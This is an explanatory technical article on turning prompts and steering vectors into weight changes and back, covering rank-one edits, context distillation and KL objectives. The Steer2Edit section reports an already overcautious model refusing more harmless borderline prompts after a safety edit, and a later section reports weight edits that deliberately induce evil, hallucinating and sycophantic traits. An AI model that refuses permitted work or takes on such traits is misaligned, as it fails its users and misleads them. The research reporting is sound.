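# Converting between inference-time interventions and weight changes in language models

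## What the two kinds of change are and why people convert between them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes, for every word or word fragment that could follow, the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, the software picks one fragment according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each text. To change the model's behavior, someone can change the weights, which is permanent, or intervene while the model runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the available methods by what they alter: prompting alters the input, steering the activations, and fine-tuning the weights. Prompting and steering are called inference-time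 interventions because "inference" means running a trained model.

People often want to turn one kind of change into the other. A company may have a long instruction that works well and want a model that behaves the same way without it. An auditor may have a model whose weights have been altered and want a readable account of what the alteration does.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every token has one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Within a layer, the attention block carries information from one token to another, and the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token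 separately. With h for the residual stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. The equations omit layer normalisation, which in most current models rescales the vector before it enters each block.

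Since every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Later layers receive only this sum, so a vector added by an engineer affects them exactly as it would if a block had added it. This is much of the reason people hope to convert between the two kinds of change.

What a block writes also has a useful form. The standard MLP block computes

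W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are bias terms, fixed vectors that the block adds whatever the input. W₂ is the block's output matrix: it brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Attention blocks have an output matrix of their own. So a block writes something that depends on the input, through its output matrix, and, where the model has an output bias, something constant as well.

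### One behaviour by three routes

Take a harmless aim: the model should give shorter answers.

The easiest way to change a model's behavior is to ask for the change in a system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places ahead of the user's message. Even a short prompt can have a large effect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, one sentence in the system message sets how much effort the gpt-oss models spend on reasoning before they answer. To get brief answers, a developer could use the sentence from *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026): "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble."

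The same sentence helps to find a steering vector. Glass and colleagues collect one set of prompts that call for brief answers and another that call for long ones. They run the model on both, record the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, average within each set, and subtract:

v = (average h on the "brief" prompts) − (average h on the "long" prompts)

This is the difference in means. There is one such vector per layer, and the experimenter has to choose where to use it. Whatever the two sets have in common tends to cancel, and what remains is, with luck, mostly brevity. It may also hold anything else that happened to differ between the sets, such as topic or tone. To steer, one drops the instruction and adds the vector at the chosen layer while the model runs:

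h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength of steering vectors and of two kinds of weight change in models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. In all three cases, the tendency toward the target first rose roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while the text was most coherent near zero and grew less coherent as the strength increased in either direction.

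The last route is fine-tuning, which trains the model further, here on many questions with short answers, adjusting the weights until such answers become likely. A weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and learns ΔW as the product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, while a steering vector of the same width has 4,096.

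Xu and colleagues put all of this into one notation. If a linear part of the network computes Wh + b, then changing the weights by ΔW and the bias by Δb changes the output by

Δh = ΔW h + Δb

A steering vector is the case with ΔW = 0 and Δb = αv, so it pushes every token it is applied to by the same amount in the same direction. LoRA in its usual form is the case with Δb = 0, and its push depends on h. At rank one, ΔW is the outer product of two vectors, so the push always lies along one direction, but its size and sign vary from token to token. A weight change can therefore affect some tokens more than others, which a fixed vector cannot do, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in converting between the two.

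Glass and colleagues also edited the weights of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to make their answers shorter. The average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7 on 300 prompts that invited long explanations, each with the brevity instruction attached. The edit multiplies whatever brevity component the activation already has, so it can strengthen the tendency but cannot create it where it is absent. It is therefore a different function from h + αv, even though both use the same direction and can shorten answers.

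### Distillation

Short sample answers capture only part of what a prompt does to a model. Distillation captures more by training a student model to match a teacher model's whole next-token distribution, including the relative probabilities of the words the teacher did not choose. In context distillation, the teacher sees the brevity instruction and the student does not, so training has to build the instruction's effect into the student's weights.

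"Match" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. It is not symmetric. With T for the teacher's probabilities, S for the student's, and the sums running over possible next tokens:

forward KL = Σ T log(T/S)

reverse KL = Σ S log(S/T)

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it penalizes a student that gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs and penalizes the student for those that are unlikely under the teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names for these behaviors, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL.

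To illustrate the difference, suppose a teacher under the brevity instruction starts its reply with "Yes" or "Correct" about equally often, and almost never with "Great", as in "Great question". Suppose also that the student's limits leave it two options.

| | "Yes" | "Correct" | "Great" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student that spreads out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
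| Student that commits | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that forward and reverse KL favour different approximations when the student cannot reproduce the target exactly. Forward KL is lower for a student that spreads its probability across the target's ways of answering, even if one reply in three then starts with flattery. Reverse KL is lower for a student that commits to a single way of answering, even though it drops another good one. If an exact match were possible, both would be zero for the same student.

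Song and Zheng treat the choice of training text separately. The student can learn from replies written by someone else, often the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies and the teacher scores each next token. A student that closely fits the teacher's replies may still do badly in use, because it then continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and may reach text that training never covered.

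### Reasons for converting

One reason to move a prompt into the weights is that a system prompt adds computation and delay whenever the model runs, especially when the prompt is long (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*). The prompt also uses up some of the limited length of text a model can handle at once. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, worked with prompts of up to 3,000 tokens.

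*SIRF* (2026) gives figures from practice for a content-moderation model trained on its own rulebook. With the rules partly in the weights, the developers cut the prompt by 13%. Median response time fell by 8.8% with 16 requests running at once and by 18.2% with 100. Accuracy hardly changed (83.5 to 83.3), but the score at the strictest operating point dropped from 71.3 to 66.9.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) observes that context distillation needs a separate training run for each new context, which is too slow for interactive use. Conversion therefore suits an instruction that stays the same over very many requests better than one that changes every week. Dong and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and trained a single artificial token to stand in for a whole prompt, which kept about 98% of the prompt's effect on task scores.

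Saving computation is a weaker reason to convert steering vectors, since adding one vector takes little compute. The obstacle to using them at inference time has been software. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not by itself let an operator edit activations. Their plug-in does, with a small slowdown. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds steering into vLLM with negligible overhead and lets operators switch it on or off for each request. An operator who runs the model and can install such tools would gain little speed by writing a vector into the weights, and would lose this per-request control.

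A developer who does not run the model can only recommend a system prompt or steering vector, and whoever does run it may leave these out. This is the case with "open-weight" models, which OpenAI defines as models whose trained weights anyone may download, run on their own machines and customise. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that after such a release the company can neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and that some deployers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections OpenAI builds into its own service. A developer who wants a behaviour to be there by default therefore has to put it in the weights, although users can still train it out.

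The main reason to convert in the other direction, from weights to a prompt or a vector, is to inspect what changed. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, treat conversion between prompts and weights as one problem with two directions. In both, the goal is to make the output distribution of the original model with the prompt as close as possible to that of the updated model without it. They recommend converting weights to a prompt when people need something they can understand, control and extend, which a matrix of millions of small changes does not allow.

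People can't read a vector like a sentence, but they can measure how far a model's activations lie along it, add it, or subtract it. Barez and colleagues describe work on "persona vectors", directions that represent traits such as sycophancy. Personality changes during fine-tuning, intended or not, correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector, so a developer can use the vector to monitor training.

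### What counts as the same behaviour

A conversion succeeds if the model behaves the same afterwards as it did before. "The same" can have three meanings, which differ greatly in how strict they are. Later sections apply them to each conversion.

The converted model computes *the same function on every input* if its next-token probabilities always match those of the original model with its intervention, apart from rounding. Proving this takes algebra, because testing can't cover every input. Comparing the weights doesn't settle it either, because different weights can implement the same function, as Barez and colleagues note.

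A conversion can also be judged by whether the two models have *the same output distribution on a reference set*. This is usually measured as the KL divergence between their next-token distributions on a chosen set of prompts. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reduce its divergence from the other, the teacher. The result applies only to those prompts and the replies used in the measurement, so a close match on the teacher's replies is weak evidence of a match on the student's own. Equal benchmark scores are even weaker evidence that two models behave the same way. On a role-playing test, one of Dong and colleagues' models scored 66.51 with the artificial token and 65.42 with the full prompt it replaced. The higher score is a good engineering result, but it also suggests that the token doesn't have quite the same effect as the prompt.

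A converted model may not show the same behaviour on inputs unlike those used in the conversion. For example, a model that learned brevity from history questions may be asked for a computer program, get a message in another language, or be told outright to write a long story. If the instruction to be brief is in the prompt, the model can take both it and the request for a long story into account. A fixed vector pushes toward brevity regardless of the request, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one kind of data may not work reliably on another. Fine-tuned weights might adapt to the request or still push toward brevity, depending on what the training examples taught.

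A model can pass a test on unfamiliar tasks without showing that lessons trained into its weights help on new kinds of problems as much as the same lessons in a prompt. Ye and colleagues trained lessons from solved mathematics problems into an 8-billion-parameter model and then tested it on IF-Eval, a benchmark of instruction following. It scored 80.8, compared with 81.3 before the training, which shows only that it had kept a skill it already had.

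## Writing a steering edit into the weights exactly

Some steering edits can be written into the weights so that the new model computes the same function as the steered one on every input, which is the strictest of these standards. Zhu and Khalili (2026) state in *WAQS* that an edit folds into a linear layer if and only if it is affine, meaning that it turns an activation x into Mx + c, where the matrix M and the vector c are the same for every input.

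If the layer computes x = Wz + b from its input z, then

M(Wz + b) + c = (MW)z + (Mb + c)

so the new weight matrix is MW and the new bias is Mb + c. An edit to the input of a layer goes on the other side, giving WM and b + Wc. An engineer computes these products once and saves the model, which then runs at its original speed. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the same multiplication to fold steering into the last matrix of an attention block, in image generators as well as language models.

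### A constant offset needs a bias

For an ordinary steering vector, M is the identity and c = αv, which gives the bias change that Xu and colleagues describe. To steer just after an MLP block, an engineer adds αv to that block's output bias.

Glass and colleagues, however, state that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights. The two papers concern different architectures. Xu and colleagues assume that every linear layer has a bias, while Glass and colleagues edited Llama, Qwen3 and SOLAR models, whose output matrices have no biases. Any matrix W maps the zero vector to zero, but adding the offset must map it to αv, so no choice of W can reproduce the offset.

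An engineer can add the missing bias, which adds 4,096 parameters per edited layer in a model of that width. The software that loads the model must then support the new bias. A program written for the original architecture may reject the file, or ignore the new vector and run the model unsteered. Zhu and Khalili describe their result as a standard checkpoint that needs no custom code, but this is true only if the model already has a bias where c must be added.

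Bias-free models can store a constant offset in the embedding table. Every token's stream starts as a row of this table, so adding αv to every row adds it to every token's stream before the first layer. This edit is exact, but it is rarely the one people want, because they usually steer in the middle layers, and a vector added to the embeddings has to pass through all the blocks before them.

### Scaling along a direction

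The other common edit works without a bias. Let d be the brevity direction, scaled to length 1. The number dᵀh measures how far an activation h lies along it, and the edit

h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh)

multiplies that component by 1 + a and leaves the rest of h alone. Setting a = −1 removes the component, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a positive value amplifies it. Applied to what a block writes, Wz, the edit gives

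Wz + a·d(dᵀWz) = (W + a·ddᵀW)z

so the new matrix is

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

The added part is the outer product of d and Wᵀd, so the update has rank one. If the layer has a bias, the bias needs the same edit: b′ = b + a·d(dᵀb).

Suppose a model is too terse and its developer wants to halve the brevity component, so a = −0.5. In a two-dimensional toy model, let d = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 0), and W be the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1.

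When the edit is applied to the activation, the block first writes Wz = (5, 0), whose component along the brevity direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The edit then adds −0.5 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.9, −1.2), which gives (4.1, −1.2).

*Editing the weights.* The matrix ddᵀW has rows (1.8, 0.48) and (2.4, 0.64). Adding −0.5 times this matrix to W gives W′ with rows (4.1, −0.24) and (−1.2, 0.68). Multiplying W′ by z gives its first column, which is again (4.1, −1.2).

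The brevity component of the result is 0.6 × 4.1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.5, half its original value. For z = (0, 1) the component starts at 0.8, so the same weights reduce it by 0.4 instead of 1.5. A positive a amplifies the component whatever its sign, so it makes a negative component more negative and pushes that token toward a longer answer.

### Every matrix that writes to the stream

Scaling a direction in the residual stream requires scaling every contribution to it. Suppose the embedding contributes 2 units along a brevity direction, an attention block 3 and an MLP block 1. Halving the total of 6 should leave 3, but editing only the attention block's matrix leaves 4.5. Leaving matrices unedited matters more when the goal is to remove the direction completely, because later layers can still read it from what those matrices write. Glass and colleagues therefore edit the token embedding and the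 output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. If a model has learned position vectors or output biases, those need editing too.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes two versions of a patch meant to strengthen safety in fine-tuned models. The first uses a single direction to edit the embedding and every output matrix. The second gives each block its own direction and uses it to edit only that block's matrices. At inference time, the second version is equivalent to a separate edit to each block's output, which no single rescaling of the residual stream can match.

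Even with one shared direction, the edited weights scale each contribution only once, but rescaling the accumulated stream after every layer compounds the effect. With a = −0.5, three layers of rescaling reduce a component present at the start to an eighth, while the edited embedding halves it. The two procedures agree for full removal, since a component set to zero stays at zero when rescaled. An engineer who has tuned a partial strength by rescaling the stream at every layer therefore can't use the same number in the weight formula.

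To shorten the model's answers, Glass and colleagues chose a separate strength for each layer, while trying to keep KL divergence from the original model low. In their preliminary tests, setting a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text. They also found that later fine-tuning can bring back a removed behaviour while leaving the weight edit nearly intact.

The model's architecture can complicate the conversion. Recent Gemma models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the effect of a change to the output matrix also passes through that normalisation. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which deals with absorbing the effect of an instruction, lists bias shifts for the original transformer design, changes to the normalisation scale for Gemma and changes to the MLP output matrix for LLaMA. Running the steered and edited models on the same prompts and comparing their next-token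 probabilities catches most mistakes. Differences well above rounding error usually mean that the engineer missed a matrix or that the steering edit was not affine.

### Edits with no exact fixed form

A steering edit that depends on the activation can still be written into the weights exactly if it is affine. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic score for a concept, f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + a constant, with A symmetric, and steer each activation along the score's gradient, 2Ax + w. The edited activation is x + α(2Ax + w), which is affine in x. They prove that among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or less give an affine edit. Steering by the gradient of a more complicated classifier has to run during inference.

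Conditional steering fails the test because it is not an affine map. If a program adds the brevity vector only when a classifier labels the question simple, the edit jumps from zero to αv at the classifier's threshold, whereas an affine map is continuous.

Many steering programs apply the edit only at the tokens the model generates, not at those in the user's prompt. This restriction is lost when the edit is written into the weights, because the same weights process both, so the converted model steers the prompt as well.

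A push that grows with the length of the activation, α‖h‖v, isn't affine either, so no combination of a matrix and a bias can reproduce it. The push is the same for h and −h, whereas a matrix would push them in opposite directions. A bias would push both the same way, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the length of h.

Whether an affine edit can be written into the weights exactly also depends on where it is applied. A block's output matrix receives only the block's own internal values, so it can't rescale the whole residual stream to which the block adds its output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes the limiting case in which an MLP block outputs zero. A shift computed from that output can only be a constant, while a shift computed from the stream can still vary from token to token. Edits that fail any of these tests must be approximated by training.

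### Choosing which components to edit

An engineer can also use the steering vector to choose which weights to change, without trying to reproduce the steering edit. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and MLP neurons. For each block, it takes the difference in means between outputs that show the target behaviour and outputs that do not, then scales it to length 1 to get the block's direction d. Each component i has its own slice Wᵢ of the output matrix, and the method adds a rank-one update λᵢ·d·kᵢᵀ to that slice.

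The derivation settles the three parts in turn. The edit should change the output only along the behaviour's direction, which forces the output side to be d. It should act most on the inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along d. Sun and colleagues express this as maximising a correlation, and the solution is kᵢ = Wᵢᵀd, scaled to length 1. The strength λᵢ depends on gᵢ, the cosine between d and what the component writes for its average input. They maximise the sum of gᵢλᵢ minus a penalty on large and numerous edits, and obtain

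λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρκ, 0) / (ρ(1 − κ))

where ρ sets how heavy the penalty is and κ how strongly it favours leaving components untouched. With ρ = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, a component with g = 0.6 gets strength 2, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

Substituting kᵢ into the update gives aᵢ·ddᵀWᵢ, with aᵢ = λᵢ/‖Wᵢᵀd‖. This is the earlier scaling edit with a separate signed strength for each head and neuron. It amplifies components that usually write toward the behaviour and weakens those that write against it. However, aᵢ can fall below −1, so a strong edit can reverse a component's contribution instead of shrinking it.

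Sun and colleagues tested refusal under two automated jailbreak attacks, which add text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused 49.9% of the attacks before the edit and 88.2% after it. Average accuracy on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The model was already overcautious, refusing 60.1% of harmless but borderline prompts, and the edit raised this to 66.4%. A steering vector that caused about as many false refusals stopped only 60.5% of the attacks. In the 70-billion-parameter version, refusal of attacks rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, which is a large loss for a method promoted as offering a better trade-off.

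Editing for truthfulness reduced accuracy on other tasks by less. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct preferred the true answer on 53.1% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 40.3%, while its average accuracy on the other tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the original judge in labelling the responses used to find the direction, the TruthfulQA score rose slightly less, to 50.6%, and accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. A third set of edits shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the MATH-500 benchmark from 6,675 tokens to 4,045.

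The edits also show where in the model a behaviour is located. Edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a small number of attention heads, while shortening the reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons across many layers. Limiting the number of edits improved the results. Sun and colleagues multiplied the score for the target behaviour by the score for general ability. Averaged over six models, the result was 0.427 for the full method and 0.076 without the part of the penalty that keeps components unedited.

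### Updates that can introduce a trait

Scaling cannot create a trait that is absent, so some methods keep d on the output side of a rank-one update but change the input side. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the average row of W. This raised refusal of harmful requests in nine safety-trained models. In Yi-6B-Chat, for example, refusal rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the model still complied with 97.7% of benign requests. But the average row times z equals the average entry of Wz, so the formula does not guarantee a push toward safety.

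Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, choose the input side so that the average push has the right sign. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and their aim is to get something similar without fine-tuning. They first split W into terms σᵢuᵢpᵢᵀ (its singular value decomposition), each of which responds to an input direction pᵢ and writes along uᵢ with gain σᵢ. With μ for the average input to the matrix, the update is

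W′ = W + α·d·qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀpᵢ) σᵢ pᵢ

For the average input, the push is α times Σ σᵢ|μᵀpᵢ|, which is never negative when α is positive. The matrix dqᵀ has the same Frobenius norm as W, so α = 0.04 gives a change 4% as large as W. Updates for different traits add exactly if they share the same μ, and approximately if each has its own.

The push can be very different for other inputs. In the toy model above, with μ = (1, 0.5), q is (5, 1). At α = 0.04, the update pushes the input (1, 0) by 0.2 along d, (0, 1) by 0.04, and (−1, 0) by −0.2. The steering vector would push all three equally, so the update is not an exact conversion of it.

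Perin and colleagues tried to induce three unwanted traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, editing only attention output matrices, mostly in the middle layers. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering vector | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
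|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama, sycophantic | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 11.5 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 99.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 4.4 | 90.5 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 60.1 |

Llama's scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within 0.15 points of the unedited model's. Coherence fell more, from 90.5 to 73.9 for the hallucination edit. The evil edit scored 70.6 on coherence, barely passing the cutoff.

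Subtracting the update suppresses a trait. When prompts told Llama to be evil, the unedited model scored 95.4 for evil, the steered model 58.7 and the edited model 0.5. Subtracting all three updates at once kept every trait score below 2, although coherence on the sycophancy prompts dropped to 61. On tests unlike the data used to derive the vectors, 11 of 12 scores for Llama moved in the expected direction, but only slightly. For example, adding the hallucination update lowered accuracy on one TruthfulQA measure from 37.6% to 35.0%, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 39.2%.

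The weight edit still did better when Perin and colleagues applied it and the steering vector at the same layer over a range of strengths. They suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights, but that can't be the reason, because the update adds α(qᵀz)d to the attention block's output, and adding the same quantity at inference time would produce the same text, apart from rounding. The more likely cause is that the amount added varies from token to token, while a fixed vector adds the same amount each time. Encoding the edit in the weights also can't explain any advantage of Steer2Edit, because its scaling could be applied to the same heads and neurons at inference time.

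## Training a prompt into the weights

Attention blocks carry information from a prompt's tokens to each later token. What they carry depends on the later token's own vector, so no affine edit (a fixed matrix and offset) can reproduce the prompt's effect on every input. Engineers usually approximate this effect by context distillation, which trains a student model without the prompt to match the outputs of a teacher model given the prompt. The teacher and student normally start as copies of one model, so the prompt is the only initial difference between them. A model steered with a vector can serve as the teacher in the same way.

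Askell and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized it. In one of the 2022 paper's experiments, an 11-billion-parameter teacher saw a task description with four examples, while the student saw only the input. The student's average score over ten tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens. Snell and colleagues regarded the teacher's score as a ceiling in most cases, but the student scores higher than the teacher in several experiments from 2026.

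### Choosing the prompt and the queries

The engineer chooses a prompt, collects training queries, and has either the prompted model (the teacher) or the model being trained (the student) write responses to them. Training then moves the student's next-token distributions on those responses toward the teacher's. Finally, the engineer compares the student with the teacher.

Training a prompt into the weights is worthwhile only if the prompt improves the teacher, which takes little compute to test beforehand. When Ye and colleagues put raw transcripts of earlier solutions in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. When they instead used general lessons that the model had drawn from its earlier solutions, accuracy rose to 77.4%.

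Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, propose measuring a safety prompt's "teacher flip rate". This is the share of harmful queries for which adding the prompt turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with three prompts each, and the flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, prompts with higher flip rates left fewer harmful answers after training, although three prompts per model is a small sample.

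The size of the prompt's effect on the teacher's probabilities is a poorer guide to how well the student will do. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers information ranging from a complete worked solution to only the problem's category. The initial KL divergence between teacher and student did not predict which student would do best. Giving a teacher more information did not always make it a better teacher, and the best choice of information varied with the task and the student's size.

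The training queries need no answers, because the teacher supplies the target. Their range matters because the student may tie the new behaviour to whatever the queries have in common. Snell and colleagues trained a model to follow one of four instructions according to an index number in the input. At first, the queries for each instruction came only from its own task. The student learned to recognise the type of text and largely ignored the number, so it still did the original task with 61% accuracy when the number called for a different one. When they mixed queries from all four tasks under every instruction, that accuracy fell to 16%, while accuracy with the right number hardly changed (68% and 70%).

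The queries for the brevity prompt should therefore include some that the prompted model answers at length, so the student learns the exceptions too.

### The two objectives

Let c be the prompt, x a query, y a response and y₍<t₎ the part of the response before token t. The teacher's next-token distribution is T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) and the student's is S(· | x, y₍<t₎), with the prompt removed. In its usual off-policy form, context distillation minimises

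L_off = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ], with y written by the teacher

where E is the average over queries and responses, |y| is the length of the response and KL(T ‖ S) is forward KL. The usual on-policy form has reverse KL, KL(S ‖ T):

L_on = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ) ], with y written by the student

Summing over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens at every position takes a lot of memory. Snell and colleagues instead estimated the teacher's distribution from 100 sampled tokens, and Ye and colleagues summed only over the student's most probable tokens.

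Other papers combine training text and KL order differently. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies forward KL to text written by the student, while Fu and colleagues use an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

Expanding the logarithms shows what each order rewards:

forward KL = −Σ T log S + Σ T log T

reverse KL = −Σ S log T + Σ S log S

In forward KL, the student can change only −Σ T log S, which is smallest when S equals T. In reverse KL, minimizing −Σ S log T alone would push the student toward the teacher's single most likely output. The other term, Σ S log S, is the negative of the student's entropy, so minimizing it counteracts this push by spreading out the student's distribution. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as a balance between these two forces. The preference for the teacher's most likely outputs disappears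 as the teacher's distribution becomes flat, and in that limit reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026).

The two orders also differ in how fast they raise the probability of a word the student almost never uses. Suppose every reply starts with either "Yes" or "Great", and the probability of "Yes" is T = 0.99 for the prompted teacher and S = 0.001 for the student. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the student's score for "Yes", before scores are converted into probabilities, is S − T = −0.989. For reverse KL the gradient is S(log(S/T) − KL), where KL is the current reverse divergence, which comes to about −0.011. Forward KL therefore pushes the score up about 86 times as hard.

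### When the student never shows the behaviour

Training on the student's own text, or on-policy training, prepares the student to continue from that text but limits what it can learn. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted mathematics problems by how often three models solved them without help. The prompted teacher saw hints drawn from the correct solutions. On problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, on-policy training captured more of the prompt's benefit than off-policy training. On problems the student failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy training helped very little, while off-policy training helped a lot.

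They then taught a model invented facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers from 4 to 32 tokens long. Off-policy training taught answers of every length quickly. With on-policy training, the model learned the short answers first and still lagged on the 32-token answers at the end of training. Hao and colleagues explain that the teacher can only correct the next token of what the student has written, so it can't usefully teach the second half of an unfamiliar answer until the student starts producing the first half. Their on-policy runs also used reverse KL, which only weakly raises the probability of words the student doesn't already use, and this probably added to the delay.

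On-policy training should therefore work well for the brevity prompt, because most models already give short answers some of the time. For a prompt that introduces a product name or an unusual reply format, training probably requires some text written by the teacher.

Hao and colleagues propose a compromise, localized context distillation. The student writes a response, the model locates the passage where the response goes wrong, and the prompted teacher rewrites only that passage, continuing from what the student wrote before it. On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.0% after this training, compared with 42.4% after on-policy training, 41.1% after an off-policy method and 31.8% without further training.

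### Students that outperform the prompted model

Ye and colleagues call their method On-Policy Context Distillation. In the mathematics experiments, Qwen3-8B solved up to 30 problems without seeing the answers and wrote general lessons from each attempt. These lessons formed a prompt of up to 16,384 tokens. A frozen copy of the model with this prompt served as the teacher, and the student trained for 50 steps on batches of 128 examples.

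On 1,000 test problems, the original model scored 75.0% without the prompt and 77.6% with it. The off-policy student scored 78.5% and the on-policy student 79.7%, averaged over three randomly chosen prompts. With the prompt that did best on validation problems, the prompted model scored 79.0%, the off-policy student 79.5% and the on-policy student 80.9%.

They also distilled system prompts that another method had optimised for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful social media posts. The table gives accuracy in percent on about 500 test items per task.

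| Model | Task | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

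The on-policy students beat the off-policy students in five of the six comparisons. But the off-policy students were trained with forward KL and the on-policy students with reverse KL, so we can't tell from the table whether the advantage comes from the source of the training text or the direction of the KL divergence.

On-policy training also did less damage to other skills. A student trained on-policy on lessons from the game Frozen Lake scored 67.1 on the instruction-following test IF-Eval, compared with 67.3 before training, while an off-policy student fell to 65.1. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student, the on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions, scoring about 4 points higher than the off-policy student.

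Freezing the teacher was important. When its weights changed along with the student's, accuracy on the puzzle game Sokoban was 18.8% instead of 53.9%, and medical accuracy was 50.0% instead of 56.8%. It is safer to update the teacher slowly toward the student. In a single-run test by Jin and colleagues, a student trained with the best teacher of this kind scored 0.3 points higher on science questions than one trained with a frozen teacher.

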